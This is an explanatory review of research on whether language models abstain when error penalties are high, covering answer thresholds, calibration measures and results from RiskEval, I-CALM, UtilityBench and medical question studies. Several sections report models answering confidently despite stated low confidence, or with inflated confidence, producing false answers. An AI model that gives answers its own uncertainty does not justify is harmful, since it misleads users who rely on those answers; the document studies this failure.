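# Whether language models act on expressed uncertainty and abstain when stakes are high

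## When declining to answer is the better choice

Most language models can state how confident they are as a number. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". It is the better choice when the expected loss from a wrong answer outweighs the expected gain from a right one. Researchers have mostly studied whether models abstain in such cases by using exam-like tests, in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer.

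Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether ten models would abstain when wrong answers were penalized. The prompt offered one point for a correct answer, nothing for the reply "ABSTAIN", and a deduction for an error, which the researchers varied up to 100 points. One of the models was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, its stated confidence averaged 67.5% across deductions of 10 points or more. This was fairly accurate, differing from its success rate by about nine percentage points. With a 67.5% chance of being right and a deduction of 10, answering loses about 2.6 points on average, while abstaining loses nothing. GPT-5-nano still answered nearly every question, and its choices matched the ones its stated confidence justified in only 0.5% of cases.

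A model can report its uncertainty reasonably well and still act as if it were certain. Does the uncertainty a model expresses affect what it does when mistakes have serious consequences? When it doesn't, is the model unable to weigh its confidence against the harm a mistake would do, or has training made it likely to answer anyway?

### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. L is the error penalty. It expresses the stakes, meaning how much a mistake costs compared with what a correct answer is worth. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

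p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

The expected score for answering is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than the answer threshold, t = L/(1 + L). In terms of odds, answering is the better choice when the odds of being right are better than L to 1.

An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has odds of 4 to 1, so it is worth giving when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3, but not when it is 9.

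| Error penalty L | Answer threshold t | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used these same three penalties, but their prompts expressed them as partial credit for abstaining, with no deduction for an error. The two schemes are equivalent because converting one to the other doesn't change which option has the higher expected score. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and an error scores 0, then subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L, for an error. With t = 0.75, for instance, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become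 1, 0 and −3.

The conversion also works for schemes that give points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026), a method of prompting models to abstain, uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being correct, so it scores better than abstaining when p is above 0.7. The scheme is therefore equivalent to an error penalty of about 2.3 with no points for abstaining.

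C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher working on machine recognition of characters, derived this rule in 1957 and analysed it further in his 1970 paper "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff". Chow's machine could reject a character and leave it for a rescan or a human inspector. The rule was to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading fell below a threshold. No other policy with the same error rate rejects fewer characters. Chow derived the threshold from the losses assigned to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. If those losses are L, 0 and −1, the threshold is L/(1 + L).

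Chow's version includes a penalty for abstaining, which the exam-like tests leave out. A person who asks an urgent question, for example, is worse off if they get no answer. If abstaining loses a points, the threshold for answering falls to (L − a)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and a = 1, an answer needs only a 0.8 probability of being correct.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule, as the paper analyses it, depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. At a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors that move an estimate across the threshold do change the decision, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

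### Where the probability comes from

Researchers commonly measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Stated confidence, also called verbal confidence, is the number or label the model gives when asked how sure it is. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers as it produces text (a token is a word or part of a word).

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both token probabilities and stated confidence on the same four-option factual questions. They took the probabilities the model gave to "1", "2", "3" and "4" at the point where it had to answer, then rescaled them using 1,000 separate questions to match the model's actual accuracy more closely. To measure stated confidence, they showed the model the question again with its own answer and asked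 it to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Either signal can be judged in two ways. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The nine points given for GPT-5-nano in the opening example were an ECE of 0.089.

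Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Some studies instead report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

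A model could be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. If it gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence every time, its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. It should answer every question at a penalty of 1 and none at a penalty of 3, but whatever the penalty, it can't use its confidence to choose which questions to answer.

Recalibration does not fix this, because the common methods rescale confidence scores without reordering the answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on questions in African languages. Recalibrating for each language lowered the calibration error but did not change the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate no higher than in English.

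When the penalty for a wrong answer fixes the confidence threshold for answering, a model can rank its correct answers above its wrong ones and still fail to abstain when it should. For example, a model that gives 99% confidence to all its correct answers and 95% to all its wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but it would answer every question at a threshold of 90%.

### Why calibration does not ensure good decisions

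A model can be well calibrated without acting on the confidence it reports. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that always answers wrongly and attaches 0% confidence to each answer, which has a calibration error of zero. Users who see the confidence figures can discard the answers, but those who see only the answers receive false information every time.

A good decision depends on four things:

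- a way to abstain that the model can actually use;
- a usable estimate of the chance that its answer is correct;
- a reading of the stakes;
- a comparison of that chance with the threshold the stakes imply.

The second and fourth correspond to two stages that Kumaran and colleagues borrow from research on human and animal decisions, in which the subject first forms a degree of confidence and then acts based on whether it exceeds a threshold. Any of the four can fail while the others work. If a prompt requires the model to pick one of four answers, the model can't abstain. Stakes are easy to identify when the prompt states a scoring rule (Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric), but people rarely include one with a question. Without one, the model has to infer that an error about an elevator's capacity limit matters more than an error about what an acronym stands for.

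In the GPT-5-nano case, the prompt supplied both the option to abstain and the penalty, and the model's stated confidence was roughly right, so the weak point seems to be comparing that confidence with the threshold for answering. But Wang and colleagues never gave the models the threshold, so a model had to work out for itself that a penalty of 10 requires about 91% confidence. They also acknowledge that a model may not act on the confidence it states. Kumaran (2026) goes further in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, arguing that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

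### Measuring the decision

The simplest measures of abstention are coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 of them right, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 20%. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. The model then scores 36 at a penalty of 1, 12 at a penalty of 3, and −60 at a penalty of 9. Never answering scores 0 at every penalty, which is a low baseline, but the model still falls below it at a penalty of 9.

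Raw totals are hard to compare across penalties because the possible losses grow with L. Dividing a score by 1 + L solves this. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, an error costs t, and the distance between the best and worst outcomes is always 1. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score their models this way from the start, and show that the average score per question reduces to

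coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

With this rescaling, the model above scores 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18 at a penalty of 1, 0.03 at a penalty of 3 and −0.06 at a penalty of 9. A model beats the always-abstain baseline only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. The rescaling does shrink the rewards at high penalties, so even a flawless model earns at most 0.1 at L = 9.

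None of this shows whether a model followed its own confidence. Threshold compliance means that a model answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues measure this with policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model's choice to answer or abstain matches the choice implied by its stated confidence and the penalty. GPT-5-nano's 0.5% was its policy consistency score.

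Policy consistency treats small and large mistakes the same, whereas regret accounts for their size. Regret is the expected score a model gives up by making the wrong choice, given its stated confidence c. It equals (1 + L) times the distance between c and the threshold t when the choice is wrong, and zero when the choice is right. A model that answers at 80% confidence under a penalty of 9 has a regret of 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, which is the loss in the last row of the table. Dividing by 1 + L leaves 0.1, the distance between confidence and threshold. GPT-5-nano averaged 0.284 on this normalised scale, so its confidence was on average about 28 percentage points short of what the penalty required.

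Policy consistency and regret are both calculated from the model's stated confidence, which makes overconfident models look better than they are. Both are informative only alongside calibration and the score itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, Qwen3-Next-Think stated 93.5% confidence on average under penalties of 10 or more, with a calibration error of 0.816. Its normalised regret was only 0.025, the lowest of the ten models, because a model whose confidence was accurate would have lost little by answering. Its actual normalised score was −0.790.

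The always-abstain baseline is also useful for checking apparent successes. Wang and colleagues also overrode each model's own choice by applying the threshold rule to its stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond, under the higher penalties, this raised GPT-5-nano's normalised score from −0.274 to 0.000, a large gain that never answering would also have achieved. The result shows that the model's confidence was low enough to justify abstaining, but it isn't evidence that the confidence could be used to pick out the few answers worth giving.

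### Missing ability or product of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it most of its knowledge and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, tends to leave its probabilities calibrated. Post-training covers everything after that. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so "I don't know" earns no more than an error.

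These stages suggest two explanations for why a model answers when it should abstain. Wang and colleagues' main finding is that abstention rates hardly change as the penalty rises. They mention both explanations, attributing the behaviour in one place to "behavioral priors" in favour of answering and in another to an "inability" to turn uncertainty into decisions.

If the cause is a capability gap, the model should also fail a test that isolates the missing capability, such as one that gives it a confidence level and a penalty and asks which choice scores better. Telling it to be careful should help little. Training it to abstain might teach it to say "I don't know" more often, or on certain kinds of question, but it should still fail to adjust its abstentions to penalties that were absent from its training.

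If training produces the behaviour, the model has the component skills but has learned to answer regardless. It should then do well when each skill is tested separately, and its internal signals should carry information about correctness that it doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. Changing what training rewards should alter the behaviour fairly quickly, and the change should extend to new penalties and new subjects. Kalai and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They attribute confident falsehoods to training objectives and to benchmarks that reward guessing, and they reject the idea of an inherent defect.

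The explanations can overlap. A model that has never been rewarded for comparing its confidence with a penalty may never have learned to do so, in which case its training left it without the skill. A model may also be able to make the comparison when asked to do it as a calculation, but fail to make it unprompted while answering a question. Successful retraining could have either taught a missing skill or brought out an existing one, so it does not by itself show which was the case. The amount of training required and the model's behaviour at penalties outside the training set are both clues. Terven and colleagues tested the latter by training models at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and running their main tests at 0.65 and 0.85.

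## What models do when a prompt states a penalty for errors

The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models respond to a stated penalty. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer to as much as 100 points, and ten models abstained about as often as before. Kalai and colleagues tested four flagship models, all of which abstained more as the stakes rose. On difficult questions with high penalties, every model in both experiments would have scored better by never answering.

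### Ten models and penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues ran their test, RiskEval, on ten models from 2025. Five were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The other five had open weights: Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n, DeepSeek-V3.2, and two that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and Qwen3-Next-Think.

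The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and a fixed sample of 128 questions from each of two other sets, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GSM8K, which contains much easier grade-school maths problems. They repeated the test at penalties from 0.1, where answering is worthwhile above 9% confidence, to 100, where the threshold is 99%.

The basic prompt described the model as "a careful expert test-taker", gave the scoring rule, and asked for its "best answer" and a numerical confidence level. A second version added an instruction to use that confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. Within each version, only the penalty size changed between runs. A separate model call extracted the decision, confidence level and answer from each response, and another call checked the answer.

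Abstention rates, stated confidence and accuracy all barely changed on the three question sets. A penalty changes the consequences of an error but not its likelihood, so it should have affected only the decision to answer. Instructing the models to use their confidence made almost no difference to that decision.

Policy consistency, the share of a model's choices that its stated confidence justified, was high at penalties of up to 5 and fell abruptly at penalties of 10 and above. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that always answers would produce the same drop. Answering is justified only when stated confidence is above a threshold that rises with the penalty, so the model's choices would stop being consistent once the threshold passed its stated confidence.

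The table gives their HLE results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are normalised, so never answering earns 0 and the worst possible result is close to −1. The last column shows the score when the researchers overrode each model's choices and submitted its answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Score from own choices | Score with threshold rule |
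|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76.1% | 0.474 | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.2% | 0.786 | 27.4% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.7% | 0.741 | 18.1% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.7% | 0.726 | 61.9% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemma-3n | 87.5% | 0.846 | 37.3% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
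| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 0.841 | 14.8% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 93.5% | 0.816 | 49.2% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The threshold rule improved every model's score, but none reached the 0 that a model would earn by always abstaining.

### Overconfidence and disregard

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. The HLE table supports this much better for some models than for others, because a model can lose points in two ways. It can answer even though its stated confidence is too low to justify answering, or it can be overconfident, stating a confidence high enough to justify an answer that is likely to be wrong.

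GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model not acting on its stated confidence. That confidence averaged about 51% on HLE, but even at the lowest penalty in the table, answering was justified only above 91%. Under this threshold rule it would have abstained on almost every question, so its policy consistency of 19% implies that it abstained on only about a fifth of them. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have removed 99% of its loss. Its confidence was too low to justify answering even though it was inflated, as its large calibration error indicates.

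Much of Qwen3-Next-Think's loss came instead from stated confidence that was far too high. Its confidence averaged 93.5%, above the threshold for answering at a penalty of 10, so answering at that penalty was often consistent with its stated confidence. Applying the threshold rule removed only about half of its loss, and the rest came from answers with stated confidence above the threshold. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rule removed just 40% of the loss.

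As with GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond, these percentages can exaggerate how useful a model's confidence was. At a penalty of 10, the rule would also raise the score to 0 for a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4.1-mini. The rule removed 80% of its loss, but its calibration error was 0.841. Its normalised regret of 0.059 means that its confidence fell short of what the penalties required by about six percentage points on average, compared with 37 for GPT-5-nano.

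The models seem to have been poor at estimating their own uncertainty on HLE. A model that always gave 50% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.25. All ten did worse, with scores from 0.332 to 0.791.

The GPQA Diamond results are better evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion. At penalties of 10 and above, four of the models had calibration errors below 0.09, so their stated confidence was roughly accurate, but they mostly acted against it. Policy consistency was only 42% for Gemini-3-Flash, 16% for both DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and GPT-5-mini, and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano.

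For three of the four models, the confidence figures also helped identify which answers were worth giving. Applying the threshold rule raised GPT-5-mini's normalised score from −0.181 to 0.007, Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.063 to 0.007 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's from −0.107 to 0.002. These positive scores are tiny, but at these penalties a flawless model could score at most 0.09, and one that never answered would have scored 0.

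A model can sometimes score higher by disregarding its stated confidence. GPT-5-nano averaged about 81% confidence on GSM8K, a set of easy problems, but got nearly all of them right. At penalties of 10 and above, only 2% of its choices matched the ones its confidence justified, yet following the threshold rule would have lowered its normalised score from 0.005 to 0.002. Low policy consistency therefore shows that a model's choices don't match its stated confidence, but the mismatch lowers its score only when following that confidence would have worked better.

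The prompts may also have encouraged answering by asking for the model's "best answer" right after giving the scoring rule. Both versions did this, including the one that explicitly told models to abstain when unsure. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of change to a deep tendency to answer, but they did not test a prompt without the phrase "best answer".

### Four flagship models on factual questions

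In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran their case study on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at default settings. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years a particular person was vice president. They did not intend the results as a ranking.

Each model first answered the questions with no scoring rule in the prompt. The researchers then added a rule to each question that offered partial credit of t for abstaining. They set t at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They collected two responses to every question and averaged the scores.

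The table shows what the models did without a stated rule and how stating one changed their scores at a penalty of 1. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores, so they may have small rounding errors.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Abstained, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
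| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, Grok 4 the most. All four abstained more as t increased. When the prompt instead said that errors carried no penalty and that the model should guess if unsure, Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%.

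The models abstained too rarely or on the wrong questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

Gemini 3 Pro was not far from the lower of those two bars. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, it got 71 questions in 100 right and 28 wrong, which would score 71 − 3 × 28 = −13 at a penalty of 3 per wrong answer. Withholding five of the wrong answers and keeping all the right ones would have raised the score to 71 − 3 × 23 = 2. The model did not make an equivalent improvement even when the prompt stated the penalty.

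Models could have made better decisions about when to abstain by checking whether their own answers agreed. Kalai and colleagues also tested this by having each model answer every question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, this check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. At a penalty of 3, those responses would score 61 − 3 × 9 = 34 per 100 questions. Without the check, the model scored below zero even when the prompt stated that penalty. The check also improved all four models' scores at every penalty when the prompt stated the rule.

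Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. But their experiment can't distinguish overconfidence from answering despite low confidence, because they didn't ask the models for confidence figures. A model that was 95% confident in its wrong answers would get the same score as one that was 40% confident in them and answered anyway. Disagreement between a model's two answers to a question is a usable sign of error, but it doesn't show that the model uses that sign when it answers only once.

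A smaller comparison in the same paper shows how strongly a scoring rule can affect behaviour. With no stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure, abstentions fell to 1.5%, correct answers rose to 21.8% and errors rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were correct, compared with over 40% of the answers it gave without the rule. This suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

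### Paying a model to abstain

GPT-5-mini was also the main model in *I-CALM*, which tested whether rewarding abstention works better than punishing errors. The experiment used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about little-known people and things. The model could answer or say "I don't know", but after abstaining it still had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had been right to abstain.

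The researchers started from the standard payoffs, shown in the first row of the table below, and changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100. The answer threshold accounts for the reward for abstaining, and "errors withheld" is the share of questions the model would have answered wrongly where it abstained instead.

| Points for correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Wrong among answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
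|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 77.6% | 67.7% |

The model answered about 69% of the questions whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 100, and over 40% of those answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, it lost an average of about 29 points per question, while saying "I don't know" every time would have gained 0.4 points per question. RiskEval had found GPT-5-mini similarly unresponsive to penalties.

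Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour far more than the penalty did, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions. A correct answer earned only 1 point, so the best policy was to abstain on every question.

The results for smaller payoffs suggest that GPT-5-mini reacted more to whether abstaining earned points than to how many it earned. With a penalty of 1 and no mention of points for abstaining, the model answered 84.8% of the questions. Offering 0.2 points for "I don't know" cut this to 68.8%. Increasing the offer to 0.8 should have made the model much more cautious, because it raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.6 to 0.9, but the model still answered 64.8%. The share GPT-4o mini answered changed even less over the same range, from 62.2% to 61.2%.

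The penalty also mattered within this range. When abstaining earned 0.2 points, introducing a penalty of 1 lowered GPT-5-mini's coverage from 76.7% to 68.8%, a bigger change than when the reward rose from 0.2 to 0.8. *I-CALM* concludes that models are far more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty. This holds for the extreme payoffs and for adding a reward where there was none, but not for every change in payoff size.

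The researchers also multiplied all three payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Behaviour stayed much the same, as it should, but this would also happen if a model made little use of the figures.

The full *I-CALM* prompt adds five general principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the standard payoffs, these reduced the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered from 69% to 56% and the share of its answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%. The researchers also compared three versions of the prompt across five models and three question sets, scoring each by the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers lost. The full prompt scored highest in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

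Even with the improvement from the full prompt, GPT-5-mini earned 4,823 points on the 14,267 PopQA questions, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by answering "I don't know" to all of them.

### Why abstention stayed flat in one experiment and rose in the other

Model size might explain why the two main experiments got different results. Most of the RiskEval models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash, while Kalai and colleagues used four companies' leading models. Neither study gave both groups of models the same prompts at rising penalties, so this explanation remains untested.

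GPT-5-mini's results show that model size alone can't explain how models respond to penalties. This small model barely reacted to penalties in RiskEval, abstained more when *I-CALM* offered a reward, and almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. It can change its behaviour in response to a scoring rule, but it has not shown that it can adjust to the size of a penalty.

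The questions differed too. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, which a model may plainly fail to recall, whereas on HLE or GPQA Diamond a model can reason its way to a plausible wrong answer. RiskEval partly tested the effect of the question set. Abstention stayed flat on all three of its sets, from grade-school maths to expert-level problems, but none of them resembled SimpleQA. PopQA does, and there a hundredfold increase in the penalty did not change GPT-5-mini's behaviour, so short factual questions are not enough to make a model react to the penalty.

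They don't seem to be necessary either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions, in which frontier models refused more often as the stated penalty grew but still failed to maximise their scores. This matches what Kalai and colleagues found with a different type of question. It makes model size a more plausible explanation, though it doesn't replace a direct comparison.

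The prompts differed in at least four ways, and researchers have tested some of them:

- **Credit or deduction.** Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, while RiskEval deducted points for errors. In a small check, Kalai and colleagues switched to deductions and got similar results. *I-CALM* found a large effect from adding a reward, but its reward also raised the answer threshold, so it changed the incentives as well as the wording.
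- **A request for confidence.** RiskEval's prompts asked for a confidence figure, and this may itself encourage answering. When *I-CALM* dropped the request from its full prompt, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. The researchers tested this at a single set of payoffs, so it shows an effect on how often the model answers, not on how it responds to penalties.
- **A stated threshold.** Kalai and colleagues' example of a rule with a penalty of 1 tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. RiskEval left models to work out the threshold themselves. Neither study compared the two approaches.
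- **The request for a "best answer".** RiskEval used this phrase throughout, so its effect is unknown.

A prompt's wording can matter more than the stakes. In *I-CALM*, with no payoffs stated, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of the PopQA questions when simply asked them, and 29% when the prompt invited it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. A rise in abstention may therefore reflect the invitation more than the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* examines whether the threshold still matters once a prompt has named abstention as an option.

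### More recent models

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers assigned each question a penalty for a wrong answer and applied it when scoring, but the prompts did not state a numerical penalty. A model therefore had to recognise for itself that a wrong medication dose matters more than a mistake in algebra practice.

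To set the penalties, language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm. Their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (correlation 0.71). Half of the 15,000 questions had a correct answer, and the rest called for a refusal, for instance because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. A model also lost points for declining a question that had an answer.

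Better problem-solving did not reliably lead to better decisions. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions that called for refusal, while GPT-5 declined 80%. On an overall scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730, slightly below GPT-5's 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered only 62% of the answerable questions but had the highest overall score, 0.823, because it declined much more often.

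Turning reasoning on made four models more accurate on answerable questions, but also more likely to answer questions they should have declined. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on answerable questions, for example, rose from 58% to 76%, while the share of the other questions it declined fell from 86% to 68%, and its overall score barely changed.

The closest thing to a test of stakes was a prompt telling models to assess the risk of a question before answering. Lei and colleagues compared it with no extra instruction and with a simple hint that refusing was an option:

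| Model | No extra instruction | Hint about refusing | Instruction to assess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The hint helped all four models substantially. The instruction to assess risk helped more than the hint only for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it hardly helped Qwen3.7 Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna. Lei and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble estimating how much harm a particular error would do. This differs from the difficulty in RiskEval, where the prompt stated the penalty.

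Stated confidence again contained information that the models' decisions to answer or refuse left out. Lei and colleagues took responses from five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and ranked them by stated confidence instead of separating answers from refusals. The overall score rose by 0.03 to 0.07 in every comparison. The gains were smaller when the prompt included the hint about refusing, which suggests that the hint had led the models to act on some of the same uncertainty.

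## What models do in medical and commercial use

In ordinary use, a model usually has to infer the stakes from the situation. Several studies have measured how often models abstain on medical questions and in commercial products when nobody states a scoring rule.

A model can have three reasons to abstain, and each calls for a different reply. If it doesn't know the answer, as with an obscure date, it can say so. If the question lacks information that anyone would need to answer it, such as a patient's weight when the dose depends on weight, the model should ask for it. If the question offers a list of options and none is right, the model should reject the list. These cases also test different abilities, since noticing that the right diagnosis is absent from a list takes a fair amount of medical knowledge.

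None of the studies below tested whether models become more cautious as the stakes rise. That would require asking the same question in settings where an error does different amounts of harm, such as asking for a drug's maximum dose once for a pub quiz and once for a patient about to receive an injection. The studies measured how often models abstain by default, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the stakes. It might have abstained even less on equally hard questions where errors do less harm. Most of the medical questions also came from exams, where guessing usually improves the score, and a model that recognised the format had little reason to think a patient was at risk.

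### Warnings about missing clinical information

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection taken from Indian medical entrance exams. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers asked every question four times, with increasingly strong wording about uncertainty:

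- C0 had no warning.
- C1 noted that some clinical details might be incomplete.
- C2 warned that the scenario might be ambiguous or partly missing, and asked the model to consider this before answering.
- C3 warned that there might not be enough information for a certain diagnosis, and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

The models had to pick one of four options and state their confidence. They could not abstain in this part of the study.

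| Model | Accuracy, C0 | Stated confidence, C0 | Accuracy, C3 | Stated confidence, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.6% | 97.1% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to account for the warnings. But the researchers added the warnings without removing any information from the questions. Accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence. GPT-5's confidence stayed close to its accuracy throughout. The results are better evidence that the other four models were overconfident, especially Mistral 7B, which was almost certain of its answers but got half of them wrong.

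The warnings somewhat reduced confident mistakes. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly with high confidence fell from 24.8% without a warning to 16.2% with the strongest one. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 18.0% to 13.0%.

In the second part of the study, the researchers let the models abstain by replacing the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice. GPT-4o chose it most often, on 38.2% of the questions, followed by GPT-4o mini (36.8%), Mistral 7B (23.8%), GPT-5 (19.2%) and Llama 3 8B (15.6%). The last three chose it less often than the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random.

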